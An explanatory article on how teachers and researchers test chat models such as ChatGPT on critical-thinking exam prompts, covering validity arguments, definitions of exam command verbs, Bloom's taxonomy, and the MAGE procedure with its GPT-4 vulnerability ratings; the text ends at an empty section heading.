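# Testing chat models on critical-thinking tasks from written exams: how the tests work and what they can show

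## What these tests are and what they are used to claim

Since late 2022, teachers and researchers have been giving chat models the questions and tasks they set students, and grading the answers as they would a student's. A chat model is a large language model that people use through conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An *exam prompt* is the question or task as students receive it, whether it comes from an exam or from coursework. The tests relevant to critical thinking use prompts that ask a candidate to analyse, evaluate or argue.

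In one experiment, researchers at the University of Reading entered ChatGPT's unedited answers in an undergraduate psychology exam whose questions included 1,500-word essays. The markers graded them alongside the students' answers without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* reports that the experiment led to a warning of a "serious threat to academic integrity". Most tests are less covert but follow the same steps. People prompt a model, grade its answer by the standards used for students, and draw a conclusion.

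A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how writing tends to continue, and it produces text by adding one likely piece after another. OpenAI designed its earlier model GPT-3 to continue whatever a user typed. It tuned ChatGPT to converse, answer questions and be helpful, according to the University of Sydney's *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing* (2022). Such a model normally selects each piece partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers of different quality. Past papers, model answers and students' essays also circulate online, so the training data may already include the prompt or answers to it. This is called *prior exposure*, and outsiders can rarely rule it out because companies seldom publish what their training data contain.

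OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and university teachers began trying their own questions on it within days. By 8 December the University of Sydney had published an academic's account of doing so with undergraduate and postgraduate exam questions, some of which required code. Dan Gillmor, who teaches journalism at Arizona State University, gave ChatGPT an assignment that students there regularly receive. "Academia has some very serious issues to confront," Gillmor told The Guardian, in a remark that the news site Futurism repeated. The same month, Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022), in *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, took the essay assessment from a current physics module at Durham University, five open-ended questions at 300 words each, and had a model write the essays. (The model was davinci-003, an OpenAI text model, according to Durham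 University's *The death of the short-form physics essay in the coming AI revolution*.)

The timing explains some of the alarm. Universities had moved many exams online during the pandemic, and some teachers had replaced multiple-choice questions with written critical-thinking questions, partly because those seemed harder to cheat on. Susnjak (2022) suggested in *ChatGPT* that this defence might now fail.

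### Two questions, one mark

Universities usually run these tests to find out whether a student could pass with the model's answer, while researchers may want to know what the model can do. The procedure can be the same for both purposes, so it is easy to mistake a result that answers one question for an answer to the other.

Whether students can use AI to complete university assessments has become a pressing question. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, found that 94% of the 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates surveyed use generative AI to support assessed work. A year earlier, Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, had urged universities to "stress-test" their assessments to check that students could not easily complete them with AI. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*,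 ran a similar test at University College London. They generated answers to eight assessments spanning the first-year mathematics curriculum, transcribed them, and had them marked blind, so that markers did not know whether a student or a model had written each answer. They concluded that mathematics departments need to redesign their assessments. This conclusion is about exams and does not depend on any view of how the model works internally.

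Researchers with similar evidence disagree about what it shows about the model itself. Susnjak concluded that ChatGPT is "capable of exhibiting critical thinking skills". Zaphir, Lodge and colleagues (2024) also wanted to know which tasks a model could pass, but in *How critically can an AI think?* they held that a model can only mimic critical thinking.

The Reading experiment shows why a mark does not resolve that disagreement. For any ChatGPT script that passed, the university's question is settled, because the markers gave it the grade they would have given a student who handed in the same text. But the model may have weighed the evidence and reached a judgement, or it may have reassembled a discussion of a standard topic that appeared many times in its training data. The script would read the same and earn the same grade either way.

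The two questions also differ in what counts as a flaw in the test. Prior exposure hardly matters to the university, since a student who submits a recycled answer still passes if nobody notices, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model can analyse an unfamiliar argument. A student can also ask for ten answers and submit the best, so scoring the best of ten is a fair test of the exam's weakness but a misleading measure of what the model usually does. If a marker misses the error in a confident but wrong answer, the student still passes, but the researcher draws a false conclusion about the model.

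Testing theorists made a version of this distinction before chat models existed. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Gregory Cizek complained that his field used "validity" for two incompatible concerns: how well evidence supports an interpretation of a score, and how well it supports a use of that score.

### The steps from an answer to a claim

*Validity* here means the degree to which evidence supports what someone concludes from a mark. Because it depends on the conclusion, nobody can certify an exam as valid for every use. Cook and Hatala (2016) give a medical parallel in *Validation of educational assessments*. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, partly because it often gives a raised reading when there is no cancer, but the same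 test remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

The most influential method for checking such conclusions comes from Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), written for the American College Testing Program. Kane starts from the idea that interpreting a score always involves an argument from the score to a claim, and that people leave most of the steps unstated. For example, they report that John got a 60 on the placement test without adding that he took it on May 6, in auditorium B, and that Professor Jones scored it. In leaving out these details, they assume that the date, the room and the scorer made no difference. People who report that "the model passed the essay question" assume even more, because they don't specify the version of the model, the wording used, which of its possible answers was marked, or who marked it.

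For a chat model's exam answer, the argument has four steps:

1. Scoring: the mark is right for this answer.
2. Generalisation: the model would earn a similar mark from other markers, on other runs and on similar prompts.
3. Explanation: the mark reflects critical thinking.
4. Extrapolation: the mark predicts how the model will perform on other tasks.

This is one of several adaptations. Kane offered lists of inferences as "examples and not as a checklist" (quoted in Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024, *The interpretation-use argument*), and the order of explanation and extrapolation varies. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* (Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues, 2021) follows a version of Kane's scheme that puts the theoretical interpretation after extrapolation. Language testers, whom Raymond and colleagues follow, put explanation first. Their order suits this case because people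 usually give critical thinking as their reason for expecting a good essay writer to do well elsewhere. In either version, each step starts from the conclusion of the one before, so a weak step weakens everything that depends on it.

Scoring depends on the criteria and the people who apply them. Cook and Hatala look for evidence in how the designers drew up the scoring scheme and chose and trained the markers. An added problem with chat models is that an answer may cite a plausible source that does not exist, and a marker who does not check will give credit for it.

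Generalisation over markers is a matter of *reliability*, the degree to which the same answer gets the same mark from different markers or on different occasions. A common measure of agreement is *rank correlation*, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how similarly two markers rank the same answers. At 1 the orders match exactly, at 0 they have no consistent relation, and at -1 one is the reverse of the other. The measure ignores how generous each marker is. Suppose one marker gives three essays 45, 55 and 65, and a colleague gives them 35, 45 and 55. Their rank correlation is 1, but if the pass mark is 40, they disagree about whether the weakest essay passes.

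Generalising from one run of a model to other runs has no close counterpart with students, who normally sit an exam once. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies ideas about validity from economic surveys to language models, points out that reliability is easy to check in a model because a researcher can sample it repeatedly, but that stability from one version of the model to the next is a new question. Zaphir and colleagues advise generating the answer several times. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) describes a programming course at the University of Tartu where the instructor graded only the first response from each system, though each system faced three versions of the course's programming tests. A single response is evidence of what a student might get on a first try, but only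 weak evidence of the model's usual standard.

Generalisation over prompts is a statistical problem. If a model answers *n* prompts and receives the marks *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, their average,

(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*,

serves as an estimate of the mark to expect on a new prompt of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, state three conditions that together justify this sort of estimate for machine-learning tests. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one population of items. And there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions can sometimes do, often at the price of a wider margin of error. A written exam fits the conditions badly: prior exposure undermines the independence, examiners pick questions to cover a syllabus instead of drawing them at random, and five essay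 questions are very few.

These defects may affect comparisons between models less than they affect the marks themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with new pictures collected in the original way. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. If essay marks behave similarly, which should be checked, then "this model writes better answers than that one" is a safer conclusion than "this model is at pass standard", though a university needs to know whether a model meets the pass standard.

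A claim about critical thinking begins with an explanation of how an answer was produced. Examiners assume that a student who writes a good evaluation of an unseen argument has evaluated it, and they hardly notice this assumption because it is difficult to write one any other way. A model that has absorbed a vast number of other people's evaluations might have another way. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, goes further and describes it as an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait, since test designers fitted and validated their interpretations on people. Even if this is not always an error, evidence that an exam measures critical thinking in students does not automatically carry over to a model.

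Extrapolation extends the claim beyond the exam. In Kane's main example, a college gives new students an algebra test, perhaps multiple-choice items in one sitting, and uses the score to decide whether they are ready for calculus. The score matters only because it is supposed to indicate how the student will use algebra in the calculus course. Similarly, someone might take a model's essay mark as a sign that the model can check a colleague's report or compare two policy proposals. Kane admits there is no sharp line between generalisation and extrapolation. Extending the claim to another essay question from the same course is clearly generalisation, and extending it to a workplace report is clearly extrapolation, but many cases in between are open to dispute.

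The university doesn't need all four steps. Once it knows that typical markers would pass typical answers from a model that students can use, it can decide how to respond, such as by moving the exam back into a supervised hall. That decision requires a judgement about values, such as how much inconvenience to students is acceptable to prevent cheating, but it doesn't require a theory of how the model produced the text. Anyone who wants to say that the model thinks critically, and will do so elsewhere, needs all four steps to hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare such steps to the spans of a bridge, because a single failure can be enough to bring down the inference. They advise researchers to look for the weakest span first. Kane had already complained in 1990 that validation research reported favourable evidence on some steps while neglecting the weakest ones. For example,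 marking the same model on twenty more exams would considerably improve the evidence for generalisation, but could leave the explanation of its marks as uncertain as before.

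## What "analyse", "evaluate" and "argue" ask for

Anyone who says that an essay mark reflects critical thinking needs a definition of the term. Test makers have often used one from a panel of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers, whom Peter Facione consulted in 1988 and 1989 at the request of a committee of the American Philosophical Association. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of written questions and the organiser circulates their replies without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. Facione published the outcome in *Critical Thinking* (1990), usually called the Delphi report.

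The panel described critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" and named six skills at its core:

- Interpretation: grasping and expressing what something means, such as a graph, a rule or an ironic remark.
- Analysis: working out how statements relate to one another as reasons and conclusions, including assumptions that nobody has stated.
- Evaluation: judging whether a claim is credible and how strongly an argument's premises support its conclusion.
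- Inference: seeing what information is missing, thinking of alternatives and drawing a conclusion.
- Explanation: stating the results of one's reasoning and giving the grounds for them.
- Self-regulation: checking one's own reasoning and correcting it.

More than 95% of the panel regarded analysis, evaluation and inference as central, against about 87% for the other three skills. One assessment expert wanted to drop interpretation, which they considered part of communication, and pointed out that analysis overlaps with ordinary reading. Another thought self-regulation was extremely difficult to assess with pencil and paper. This is a problem for written exams, because a candidate who caught and corrected a mistake may hand in the same sentence as one who never made it.

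The panel also listed the dispositions of an ideal critical thinker, who is inquisitive, fair-minded, willing to reconsider and diligent in looking for relevant information. Someone may have the skill to judge whether a piece of information is true and still not do so, as the Center for Assessment (2021) points out. Exam prompts give little evidence about dispositions, because a candidate who is asked to "evaluate" already knows which skill to use. A chat model that evaluates a weak argument well on request may still fail to challenge the same argument when a user mentions it during another task.

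Facione's panel left it to others to say what makes analysis or evaluation good. In *Universal Intellectual Standards*, Elder and Paul offer eight standards: clarity, accuracy, precision, relevance, depth, breadth, logic and fairness. A statement can meet some of these and fail others. In their examples, "Most dogs are over 300 pounds in weight" is clear but inaccurate. "Jack is overweight" may be clear and accurate, but it isn't precise, because Jack could be one pound overweight or 500. The slogan "Just say No!" is clear, accurate, precise and relevant, but it is a shallow response to drug use among young people.

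Peter Ellerton, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, combined the two lists. *The Skills and Values of Inquiry* (Ellerton, 2016) separates cognitive skills, which are things people do with knowledge, from values of inquiry, such as precision and coherence, which people apply while using those skills. Dispositions are a third component, called virtues. Any skill can be paired with any value. In the grid in Ellerton's *The Critical Thinking Matrix*, categorising with clarity means giving unambiguous criteria for each category, and categorising with accuracy includes avoiding hasty generalisations.

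Zaphir and colleagues applied this scheme to chat models, using the verb in the prompt to name the skill and the values as criteria for grading the answer. They chose eight values that many disciplines share: clarity, accuracy, precision, depth, breadth, coherence, relevance and significance. Their list omits fairness, which Elder and Paul include, so a marker who uses only these eight would have to penalise a slanted essay under another heading, probably breadth. Still, the scheme lets researchers ask whether ChatGPT's analysis of a text is accurate and, separately, whether it is deep, which is more exact than asking whether ChatGPT can analyse the text.

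### One ability or many

The Delphi list suggests that a person has one skill of evaluation and uses it on poems, drug trials and bus timetables. Educational philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s. Robert Ennis held that teachers can teach critical thinking separately from the content of any subject. John McPeck denied that there was any such general skill to teach. *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction* quotes him as writing that "thinking is always thinking about X". Someone who finds the flaw in a drug trial is using knowledge of drug trials, and McPeck thought the skill consisted of little else.

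Some evidence favours McPeck. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Is Critical Thinking a General Talent?* gives the example of twelve-year-olds who have learned the rules of arithmetic and can spot errors in long division, but cannot apply that skill when deciding how much food and water some gerbils need. McPeck's slogan that thinking is always thinking about something is less convincing than this evidence. Speaking is also always about something, but that doesn't mean there are no general speaking skills.

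Ennis replied in 1989 by separating three claims that people had been treating as one. The first is that thinking well in a domain requires knowing about it. The second is that fields differ in what they accept as a good reason, as mathematics and history do. The third, McPeck's, is that the idea of a general thinking skill makes no sense. Ennis found something valuable in the first two, but thought all three too vague, since nobody had said how large a "domain", a "field" or a "subject" is. The Delphi panel had taken a middle position, holding that the skills "transcend specific subjects" but that using them well often takes specialist knowledge.

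If Ennis is right, the topic of a prompt is incidental, and marks from history, biology and law are all evidence about one ability, so it makes sense to average them. If McPeck is right, a mark in history is evidence only about history. Each subject then needs its own test and expert markers, and an average across subjects doesn't measure any particular ability. On the middle view, a student's low mark could reflect either poor reasoning or a lack of knowledge. A chat model's knowledge is so broad that ignorance is a less likely explanation for a low mark, but for the same reason knowledge may explain more of a high one.

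### Five verbs in the exam boards' glossaries

A *cognitive verb* is the word in an exam prompt that names the kind of thinking required. Exam boards publish glossaries of these verbs so that candidates know what to do, so the glossaries are also a good place to check what a model's answer had to contain.

Three sets of definitions show how much the meanings of exam command words vary. The *Glossary of cognitive verbs* (2018) is from QCAA, the curriculum and assessment authority of Queensland, Australia. AQA, one of England's exam boards, takes most of the terms in its *Command words* from a list by the national regulator, Ofqual. The International Baccalaureate's *Command Terms Defined* (2017) covers programmes that schools teach in many countries.

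| Verb | QCAA | AQA | International Baccalaureate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Examine the parts of something and their relationships; "determine the logic and reasonableness of information" | "Separate information into components to identify their characteristics" | "Break down in order to bring out the essential elements or structure"; interpret information to reach a conclusion |
| Evaluate | Weigh up "strengths, implications and limitations"; judge merit, value or significance by criteria | "Judge from available evidence" | "Make an appraisal by weighing up the strengths and limitations" |
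| Argue | "give reasons for or against something"; debate an issue; persuade or try to prove | "Present a reasoned case" | No definition in this list |
| Justify | Give reasons or evidence for an answer; show how a conclusion is right or reasonable | "Support a case with evidence" | "Give valid reasons or evidence to support an answer or conclusion" |
| Explain | Make something clear by "describing it in more detail or revealing relevant facts" | "Set out purpose or reasons" | "Give a detailed account including reasons or causes" |

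The boards agree most closely on "justify" and least on "explain". A detailed description of a recession that leaves out its causes could satisfy Queensland's definition of "explain" but would fail the International Baccalaureate's. AQA's definition also varies by subject. Its *Command words* for politics defines "explain" as showing knowledge and understanding and using relevant examples, while its *Command words* for drama defines it as clarifying something by giving more detail.

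Queensland's definition of "analyse" includes judging whether information is reasonable, which the Delphi panel classed as evaluation. The panel's definition of "analysis" is narrower than the three in the table, because it concerns reasons and the claims they support. A student can analyse the causes of a flood well, in the everyday exam sense, without encountering an argument, so a high mark on such a question is weak evidence of analysis as the panel defined it.

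Definitions of "argue" differ on how one-sided the answer may be. *Command Terms*, a list for students and staff in International Baccalaureate schools, gives persuasion as the purpose. SCSA's *Glossary of key words in the formulation of questions* (2016), from Western Australia, allows a case for a given view, against it, or both. Every definition of "evaluate" calls for a judgement, but only Queensland's mentions criteria. AQA's short definition doesn't mention strengths, whereas *Evaluate*, a guide for International Baccalaureate students, says that an essay that discusses only limitations will get a mid-range mark at best.

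The boards know that these definitions are loose. VCAA's *Glossary of command terms*, from the Australian state of Victoria, tells teachers not to read the terms too prescriptively, because an "evaluate" question calls for a different response in mathematics than in history. Queensland has gone further and dropped dictionary-style definitions. QCAA's *Publication of the new Cognitive verb framework* (2025) encourages schools to stop using the 2018 glossary from 31 December 2025. The replacement, QCAA's *Cognitive verb framework* (2025), gives the purpose of each mental operation and leaves the techniques to each subject. In the new framework, to analyse is to break down information and "reveal aspects that are not immediately obvious". In physics that can mean calculating gradients, fitting trendlines and working out how random errors carry through a calculation. This is much closer to McPeck's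 view than to the idea of a single skill of analysis, so readers learn little from the finding that a model "can analyse" unless the researcher also gives the subject and the definition.

### One passage, five prompts

To see how the three instructions differ, suppose an exam paper contains this passage: "A town made its buses free in January. Over the next year, bus journeys rose by 30% and car traffic in the centre fell by 4%. The mayor says that free buses have cut car traffic and should therefore become permanent."

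- "Explain how bus journeys could rise by 30% while car traffic fell by only 4%." A sufficient answer gives a cause. Perhaps most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle, or perhaps so few people took the bus before that 30% more is still a small number. Restating the figures at greater length is not enough by the International Baccalaureate's definition.
- "Analyse the mayor's argument." The answer must identify the conclusion (keep the buses free), the claim that supports it (free buses cut traffic), the evidence for that claim, and at least one unstated assumption, such as that nothing else reduced traffic that year. It need not say whether the argument is any good.
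- "Evaluate the mayor's claim that free buses cut car traffic." Here the candidate has to reach a verdict and support it. The timing fits the claim, but there is no similar town to compare with, and a rise in fuel prices could have had the same effect. "The figures are consistent with the claim but too weak to establish it" would do, with those reasons. A list of strengths and weaknesses with no verdict would not.
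- "Argue for or against keeping the buses free." The answer must take a side and give reasons that bear on the decision, including some that the passage leaves out, such as lost fares or the needs of people without cars. Whether it must also answer an objection depends on the board.
- "Which would test the mayor's claim better, a survey of passengers or traffic counts from a similar town that kept its fares? Justify your choice." The candidate must choose one and connect the reason to the claim. The traffic counts suggest what would have happened without free buses, while the survey could show how many passengers had left a car at home. Either choice could pass.

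A candidate can hardly evaluate the mayor's argument without first doing some analysis, though they can analyse it and stop there. The framework from ACER, an Australian educational research organisation, is based on the assumption that people use these skills at or nearly at the same time in realistic tasks. If so, the mark for an "evaluate" answer always reflects several skills, and a table of a model's marks by verb shows how it did on each kind of task rather than on each separate skill.

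### Whether a higher verb means harder thinking

Much of the advice about AI-proof exams assumes that some verbs demand more than others. This assumption usually goes back to Benjamin Bloom, whose group published a classification of educational goals in 1956 with six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A revised version from the early 2000s uses verbs: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. It moved evaluation from the top level to the fifth, below "create". People often forget that it also added a second dimension for the kind of knowledge involved. Explaining normally counts as "understand", the second level, while arguing and justifying have no level of their own.

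Zaphir and Hansen (2024) argue in *The trouble with Bloom's taxonomy in an age of AI* that the skills in the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy depend on one another and do not form the ladder of difficulty that teachers often take them for. Their counterexample is the prompt "Define life", nominally an "understanding" task. A student could repeat the textbook list of respiration, reproduction and response to stimuli. A better student might notice that some definitions would include stars or whole ecosystems, and then have to think about what a definition is for.

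Exam boards rank these verbs differently. The International Baccalaureate's 2017 list puts "analyse" in the top band with "evaluate", and "compare" one band lower. Its *Psychology guide* (2025) puts "analyse" one level below "evaluate", but raises "compare and contrast" to the same level as "evaluate". QCAA's *Overview of cognitive verbs in the Australian Curriculum v9.0* (2024) puts "apply" in the same category as "analyse", while Bloom's scheme puts it one step below. The Delphi panel declined to rank its skills, and Facione warned readers not to treat the order of the list as a hierarchy.

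An "evaluate" question with a well-known answer is the hardest case for the ladder. A standard essay task in International Baccalaureate psychology is to evaluate schema theory, the idea that people interpret and remember things by fitting them into mental frameworks they already have. Revision guides set out the theory's strengths and limitations and often supply a balanced conclusion. A student who has memorised such a page can meet the board's whole definition of "evaluate" by recall, the lowest level of Bloom's scale. The "explain" prompt about the buses uses a lower-ranked verb, but no revision guide contains the answer.

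Changing a question's verb does not by itself rule out an answer from memory. To show how a question can be made to require critical thinking, Zaphir and Lodge take a question about the part Australia played in the First World War and turn it into one that asks students to evaluate how the war affected the country's cultural identity. They say the second version takes more sophisticated skills, but warn that this kind of redesign is "messier than it appears to be". The second version also has a stock answer, about the legend that the nation was born at Gallipoli and the usual objections to it. An examiner who wanted to rule out recall would do better to change the material, for example by supplying an unfamiliar letter from a soldier and asking how far it supports the legend. This matters even more with a chat model, which may have been trained on thousands of essays about Gallipoli.

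Bloom's levels are useful for comparing prompts on the same material, where moving from "analyse" to "evaluate" adds a demand, as it did with the mayor's argument. But prompts on different material can't be ranked by their verbs, and most comparisons of models by Bloom level use different material at each level.

### What happened when researchers sorted model results by level

Two studies of early versions of ChatGPT seem at first to confirm the ladder. In *Evaluating Academic Answers Generated Using ChatGPT*, Fergus, Botha and Ostovar (2023) used end-of-year papers from two chemistry modules at the University of Hertfordshire. They pasted each question into a new chat, marked the response with the students' mark scheme, had a second marker check the marking, and assigned each question to one or two of Bloom's levels. ChatGPT scored 34.1% on the first-year paper and 18.3% on the second-year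 paper, both below the pass mark of 40%.

The individual marks appear to fall steeply as items move from understanding to application and analysis. The unweighted average is about 33% for the nine items that the researchers classed purely as "understanding" and about 19% for the twelve that mixed understanding with application. The remaining nine, which involved application alone or with analysis, all scored zero.

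But the zeros had little to do with the levels in Bloom's taxonomy. Across both papers, 19 items scored zero, and for 11 of those the markers recorded that ChatGPT had given no answer. Some questions referred to a chemical structure in a figure, which the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not process. Others required a drawing or a graph, and one set concerned a drug too recent for its training data. Within the "understanding" level, marks ranged from 0 to 88. One of the zeros was for counting the stereogenic carbon centres in penicillin (carbon atoms whose arrangement in space gives a molecule its handedness). The correct number is three, but ChatGPT answered one, four and five on three different accounts. Fergus and colleagues classed no item in either paper above analysis, so the study provides no evidence about how well ChatGPT evaluates or argues.

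Cheong (2025), in *ChatGPT's Performance Evaluation in Spreadsheets Modelling to Inform Assessments Redesign*, covered more of the scale and dealt better with prior exposure. According to Research Pod's account of the study, Cheong wrote new questions that had never been online and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5. They formed two quizzes of five linked questions each, one about finding the best deal on a computer and the other using a simulation to estimate COVID-19 infections among people in a queue.

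Cheong tested ChatGPT with four kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with an instruction to think step by step, the question after one solved example, and the question after one solved example that showed the reasoning. Given the question alone, ChatGPT did well up to the third level, "apply", but made many mistakes from the fourth, "analyse", upwards. The step-by-step instruction brought modest gains up to level five. A solved example brought very large gains at levels three and four, and an example with its reasoning brought very large gains at level five, but none of these additions helped at level six.

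These gains show that the level of the question did not determine what the model could do. ChatGPT 3.5 failed an "analyse" question in one form but did much better on it after seeing a similar problem solved. Its errors support this too, because at the higher levels it often chose the correct function or method but then miscalculated. Ten questions are also very few for six levels. If a later question in a quiz used the result of an earlier one, a single error could have lowered the score at every level above it.

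Cheong advised teachers to concentrate on level four and above, where ChatGPT was less effective. That may be good advice about what students should practise, but it is out of date as a defence against AI, because the Hertfordshire and Singapore results come from models that could not see figures or reliably do sums. Current chat models can do both. The studies are now mainly useful as a warning about method. If a researcher sorts a new model's marks by verb and finds lower marks for the higher-level verbs, the first thing to check is whether those questions also had more figures, longer calculations or less familiar content. A cleaner test would keep the material the same and change only the verb, as in the bus example.

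### Standardised critical-thinking tests

Some researchers and employers use purpose-built tests instead of exam prompts. The Watson-Glaser test presents short passages with multiple-choice questions about inferences, assumptions and the strength of arguments. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test is also multiple-choice, and Facione explains in *Critical Thinking What it is and Why it Counts* that the Delphi report supplied its conceptual basis. In the Ennis-Weir test, candidates read a letter to a newspaper that argues for a ban on overnight street parking, then write an assessment of its reasoning, paragraph by paragraph.

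These tests are based on Ennis's view rather than McPeck's. They are designed to require as little specialist knowledge as possible so that the score reflects reasoning. Zaphir and colleagues therefore object that the Watson-Glaser and California tests measure skills out of context and are of little use for finding out whether a particular assignment is vulnerable to AI. A university that wants to know whether ChatGPT can pass its history essay has to test it on that essay.

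For someone studying the model itself, the choice is less clear. An answer key removes disagreement between markers, and everyday content makes it harder to mistake subject knowledge for reasoning. But a ticked box doesn't show why a candidate chose that answer, and the key can be wrong or debatable. In *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*, Ennis advises anyone considering such a test to take it themselves, compare their answers with the key, and check that the test rests on a defensible idea of critical thinking. A model may also have seen the questions before, since employers use Watson-Glaser to screen applicants and practice questions are widely available online.

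The Ennis-Weir format is the closest of the three to a good "evaluate" prompt, because it supplies a letter that argues about an everyday subject and requires a written judgement of the argument. It is less suitable for testing models because everyone gets the same letter, which dates from the 1980s. A researcher could keep the format and write a new letter for each test, but would have to show that the new letters were equally difficult.

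## How a test is built from an exam prompt

To test a chat model on an exam prompt, a tester must decide what to type, how many answers to collect and whose work to compare them with. Zaphir and colleagues developed a procedure for the first decision, called MAGE (mapping, AI vulnerability testing, grading and evaluation). It is meant for teachers who want to know whether ChatGPT could pass a particular assignment. The main idea is to ask the model the same question in several ways and see how much help it needs.

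### The four steps of MAGE

The worked example is the essay question "What caused the sinking of the Titanic?" In the mapping step, the teacher identifies the one cognitive skill the question requires and picks values of inquiry to use as criteria. The researchers mapped this question to explanation and chose accuracy and precision. For each criterion they wrote three *grade descriptors*, sentences describing an answer that earns a high grade, a pass or a fail. On accuracy, an answer with "minor errors" passes and one with "multiple inaccuracies" fails.

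In the testing step, the teacher gives the model three versions of the question:

- The original version, exactly as students receive it.
- A minimally adapted version, which names the skill with a cognitive verb: "Describe the causes of the sinking of the Titanic."
- A prompt-engineered version, which adds detailed instructions. Here the researchers cast ChatGPT as a tutor who explains in "highly accurate and precise, specific detail", and asked for an essay with a separate paragraph on each cause.

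The words "accurate" and "precise" come from the marking criteria. Using them is realistic because students often receive the criteria in advance, and Zaphir and colleagues point out that copying the criteria into a prompt would be trivial. The researchers advise generating each answer several times but don't specify how many times, or which grade to record when the answers differ.

In the grading step, markers who know the subject apply the descriptors. All three Titanic answers got a high grade for accuracy. The first two failed on precision because they lacked detail, and the engineered version passed.

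The evaluation step uses these grades to rate vulnerability on each criterion as minor, low, moderate or major. Accuracy was rated a major vulnerability because ChatGPT got a high grade from the unaltered question. Precision was rated low because only the engineered version passed.

### The desert artwork

The full case study is a reflective writing task from an undergraduate biology course. Students choose a piece from an exhibition by an artist living in Australia. In up to 500 words, they describe the relationship to the desert it portrays and how this differs from their own cultural attachment to the bush. The researchers mapped the task to reflection. It also requires students to interpret an artwork, but the test omits this skill because each test covers only one. The criteria were significance, relevance, depth and coherence.

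The minimally adapted version added only a request for 500 words of reflective writing. In the engineered version, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was an art student who had always lived in Alice Springs, spoke the local Aboriginal language and cared about preserving the heritage of its people. They named a painting, *Bush Plum Dreaming* by Josie Petrick Kemarre, and explained that it depicts an edible berry bush, one of the few food sources in a vast desert. They also asked it to express kinship with the artist, pride, and gratitude towards Indigenous art.

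| Criterion | Original | Minimally adapted | Prompt-engineered | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Fail | Fail | High | Low |
| Relevance | Fail | Fail | High | Low |
| Depth | Pass | Pass | High | Moderate |
| Coherence | Pass | Pass | High | Moderate |

ChatGPT invented an artist and an artwork in its answers to the first two versions. In its answer to the original version, it also said it was an AI and discussed what other people might have experienced. Zaphir and colleagues rated the task's overall vulnerability as low and concluded that the task needed no changes, because a student would have to put so much of their own thinking into the prompt.

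A student who has seen the exhibition can name a painting in seconds, and can make up a biography and some feelings almost as quickly. The researchers probably made up the Alice Springs childhood in their own prompt. The markers failed ChatGPT for describing a painting that doesn't exist, but gave it a high grade for reflecting on a life that was probably also invented. They had little choice, because they could look up the painting but had no way to check the childhood.

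The low rating also depends on which of Zaphir and colleagues' two scales the reader uses. In the Titanic example, a task is moderately vulnerable if the model's answer either passes with minimal adaptation or gets a high grade with prompt engineering, while in the artwork case the answer has to do both. For significance and relevance, the answer failed with minimal adaptation but got high grades with prompt engineering, so both are rated moderate on the first scale and low on the second.

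The second scale has a worse problem for a university, because it can rate a question's vulnerability as low even when any student could paste in the question and pass. If all three versions of a question, including the original, get a plain pass, the vulnerability is moderate on the first scale but only low on the second, where a moderate rating requires a high grade. The three grades themselves are more useful than either scale.

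### What GPT-4 could do in October 2023

Zaphir and colleagues applied the procedure to six skills across several disciplines, using the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4. Their ratings date from October 2023 and are now out of date. A rating of "major" means the model did well with little or no help.

| Skill | Clarity | Accuracy | Precision | Breadth | Depth | Relevance | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
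| Reflection | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Interpretation | Major | Major | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Justification | Low | Low | Low | Major | Low | Major | Low |
| Evaluation | Moderate | Major | Major | Major | Low | Major | Low |
| Analysis | Low | Moderate | Major | Major | Low | Major | Low |
| Explanation | Major | Major | Moderate | Moderate | Major | Low | Low |

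The table has no row for "argue". The nearest skill is justification, but supporting an answer with reasons is a narrower task than taking a side in a dispute and defending it. The table also has no column for coherence, though the researchers' summary lists coherence as a major vulnerability for justification.

The testing was less systematic than the table makes it look. The researchers tested each skill twice, with four criteria each time, so they had eight results per skill to fill seven columns, and at most one rating in each row can come from more than one task. Differences between skills may therefore simply be differences between tasks. Relevance, for instance, is a major vulnerability for analysis but a low one for explanation, and it would be strange if GPT-4 could stick to the point when analysing but not when explaining. The Titanic question got a low rating for precision, but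 the rating for explanation in the table is moderate, presumably because another task came out differently.

Zaphir and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such a small sample, but they suggest that teachers might use the results to shift marks away from vulnerable criteria, for example by rewarding precise interpretation instead of accurate interpretation. For essential criteria, they recommend other approaches, such as supervising the assessment. This seems the better advice, because one task per rating is weak evidence for changing what teachers reward.

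Only the significance column is uniform. The researchers report that in almost all cases ChatGPT did not identify which information was important or why, but that it could do well on this criterion once the prompt contained that information.

### How much of the thinking came from the prompter

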